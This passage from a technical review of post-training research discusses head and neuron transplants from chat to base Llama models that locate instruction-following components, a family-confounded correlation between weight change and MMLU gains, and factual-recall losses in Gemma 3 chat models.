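A correlation between a direction and a behaviour doesn't prove that the weights cause the behaviour. Sun and colleagues tested whether they do by copying the weights of single attention heads or MLP neurons from a chat model into its base model. They used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B, and six kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as answering in capital letters or without commas.

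They needed a more sensitive measure than the text of the answer. For each kind of instruction, they ran the chat model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference between the residual streams at one position. The result is a direction that represents "this instruction applies". A transplant's score is how far it moves the base model's stream in that direction, as a share of the gap between the base and chat models.

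Neurons in the early layers scored highest. Disabling a few heads in the middle layers of the chat model badly damaged its performance, but restoring them in the base model helped little. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons supply the signal, middle heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into output. The critical heads also attend more to the instruction in the chat model than in the base model. Post-training seems to have kept these components but changed what they do, so finding the same components in both models doesn't show that they do the same thing.

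Copying the top 5 per cent of heads and neurons together recovered a substantial part of the chat model's instruction following at all three sizes. If the delta is spread evenly, 5 per cent of it has √0.05, or 22 per cent, of its norm. In Llama 3.2 3B, that would lower ε from 0.110 to about 0.025. A random 5 per cent would have the same ε, so the result depends on which components are copied. Disabling a fairly small set of early neurons made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the collapse, so their effects aren't additive.

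Sun and colleagues studied only the six kinds of instruction because the others in the same benchmark gave directions too weak to use. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours at 3B and 20 days at 13B, so they mostly relied on an estimate that multiplies each weight change by the gradient of the score. The estimate's top 1,000 neurons overlap with the exact test's by 80 per cent at 3B, 53 per cent at 8B and 49 per cent at 13B. Any difference between model sizes in where the neurons are could therefore come partly from the estimate being less accurate for larger models.

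### The correlation with MMLU gains

One result seems to link weight distance directly to function. Across the eight pairs, Wang found a correlation of 0.819 between ε and the gain in MMLU score from base to chat model. The pairs with the smallest ε (Mistral and the two larger Qwen models) gained nothing or lost up to 2 points, while Gemma 2 and the two Llama 3.2 models gained 5 to 9 points.

Differences between families are enough to produce this correlation. Suppose a pair's gain depends only on its release: 0 points for Mistral and all three Qwen2.5 models, 3 for Llama 3.1 (close to the loss in the layer swap), and 7 for Gemma 2 and both Llama 3.2 models. Then ε has no effect within any release, but the correlation across the eight pairs is still 0.81, almost the published value.

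The layer swaps give a rough estimate of how post-training changed Qwen2.5's MMLU score, because a chat model with all its layers taken from the base model is almost the base model. The estimated change is −0.9 points at 0.5B, +0.5 at 3B and −1.2 at 7B. The 0.5B model's weights moved about four times as far as the 3B model's, with no sign of a larger gain. Llama 3.1 8B has the same ε as Qwen2.5 0.5B but gained almost 3 points.

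The recipe could easily affect both the weight change and the change in MMLU score. A long post-training run with many exam-style questions would move the weights further and also raise the scores, but the scores would rise less if the developer had already put such questions into pretraining. Wang warns against reading too much into eight pairs and notes that the scores are uncertain by about 1.2 points. Wang also says that a small ε could still go with a large change on tests of instruction following.

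### Factual recall in Gemma 3 at two sizes

Multiple-choice questions may also hide losses, because recognising the right answer is easier than producing it. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked four base models and their chat versions for the areas of 100 places. They sampled 8 to 12 answers per place from each model and counted the most frequent one as correct if it was within 5 per cent of the true value. The table gives the results when both models in a pair complete an unfinished sentence, and when the chat model is instead asked an ordinary question through its chat template.

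| Pair | Base, completion | Chat, completion | Chat, question | Base minus chat (question) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

The larger Gemma 3 model lost 0.29 and the smaller one lost 0.35, but with 100 questions that gap is only six answers and may be chance. In a full test with six kinds of fact, where only the weights differed, both sizes lost 0.085. Gemma 2 27B lost nothing in that test and Mistral Nemo lost 0.016. At 27B, the two Gemma generations differ much more than the two sizes of Gemma 3 do, which suggests that the recipe explains the loss better than size does.

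Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model forgot facts, partly because they found that the correct answer often disappears from its samples altogether. In Gemma 3 12B, the share of questions with at least one correct sample falls from 0.84 to 0.47. This shows that the model recalls less under these prompts, but the facts may still be in its weights. Chat models often give less varied samples, which would lower the share even if no facts were lost. The prompts are also bare unfinished sentences, which are an unusual input for chat models.

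Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the general claim that post-training changes only style. Lin and colleagues found that factual tokens mostly stayed the same in 7B models, but they let the base model read the chat model's answer, whereas here each model had to produce the number itself. The size of the weight change in these four pairs is unknown. Measuring ε for both generations of Gemma at 27B would show whether the weights also changed more in the pair that lost more facts.
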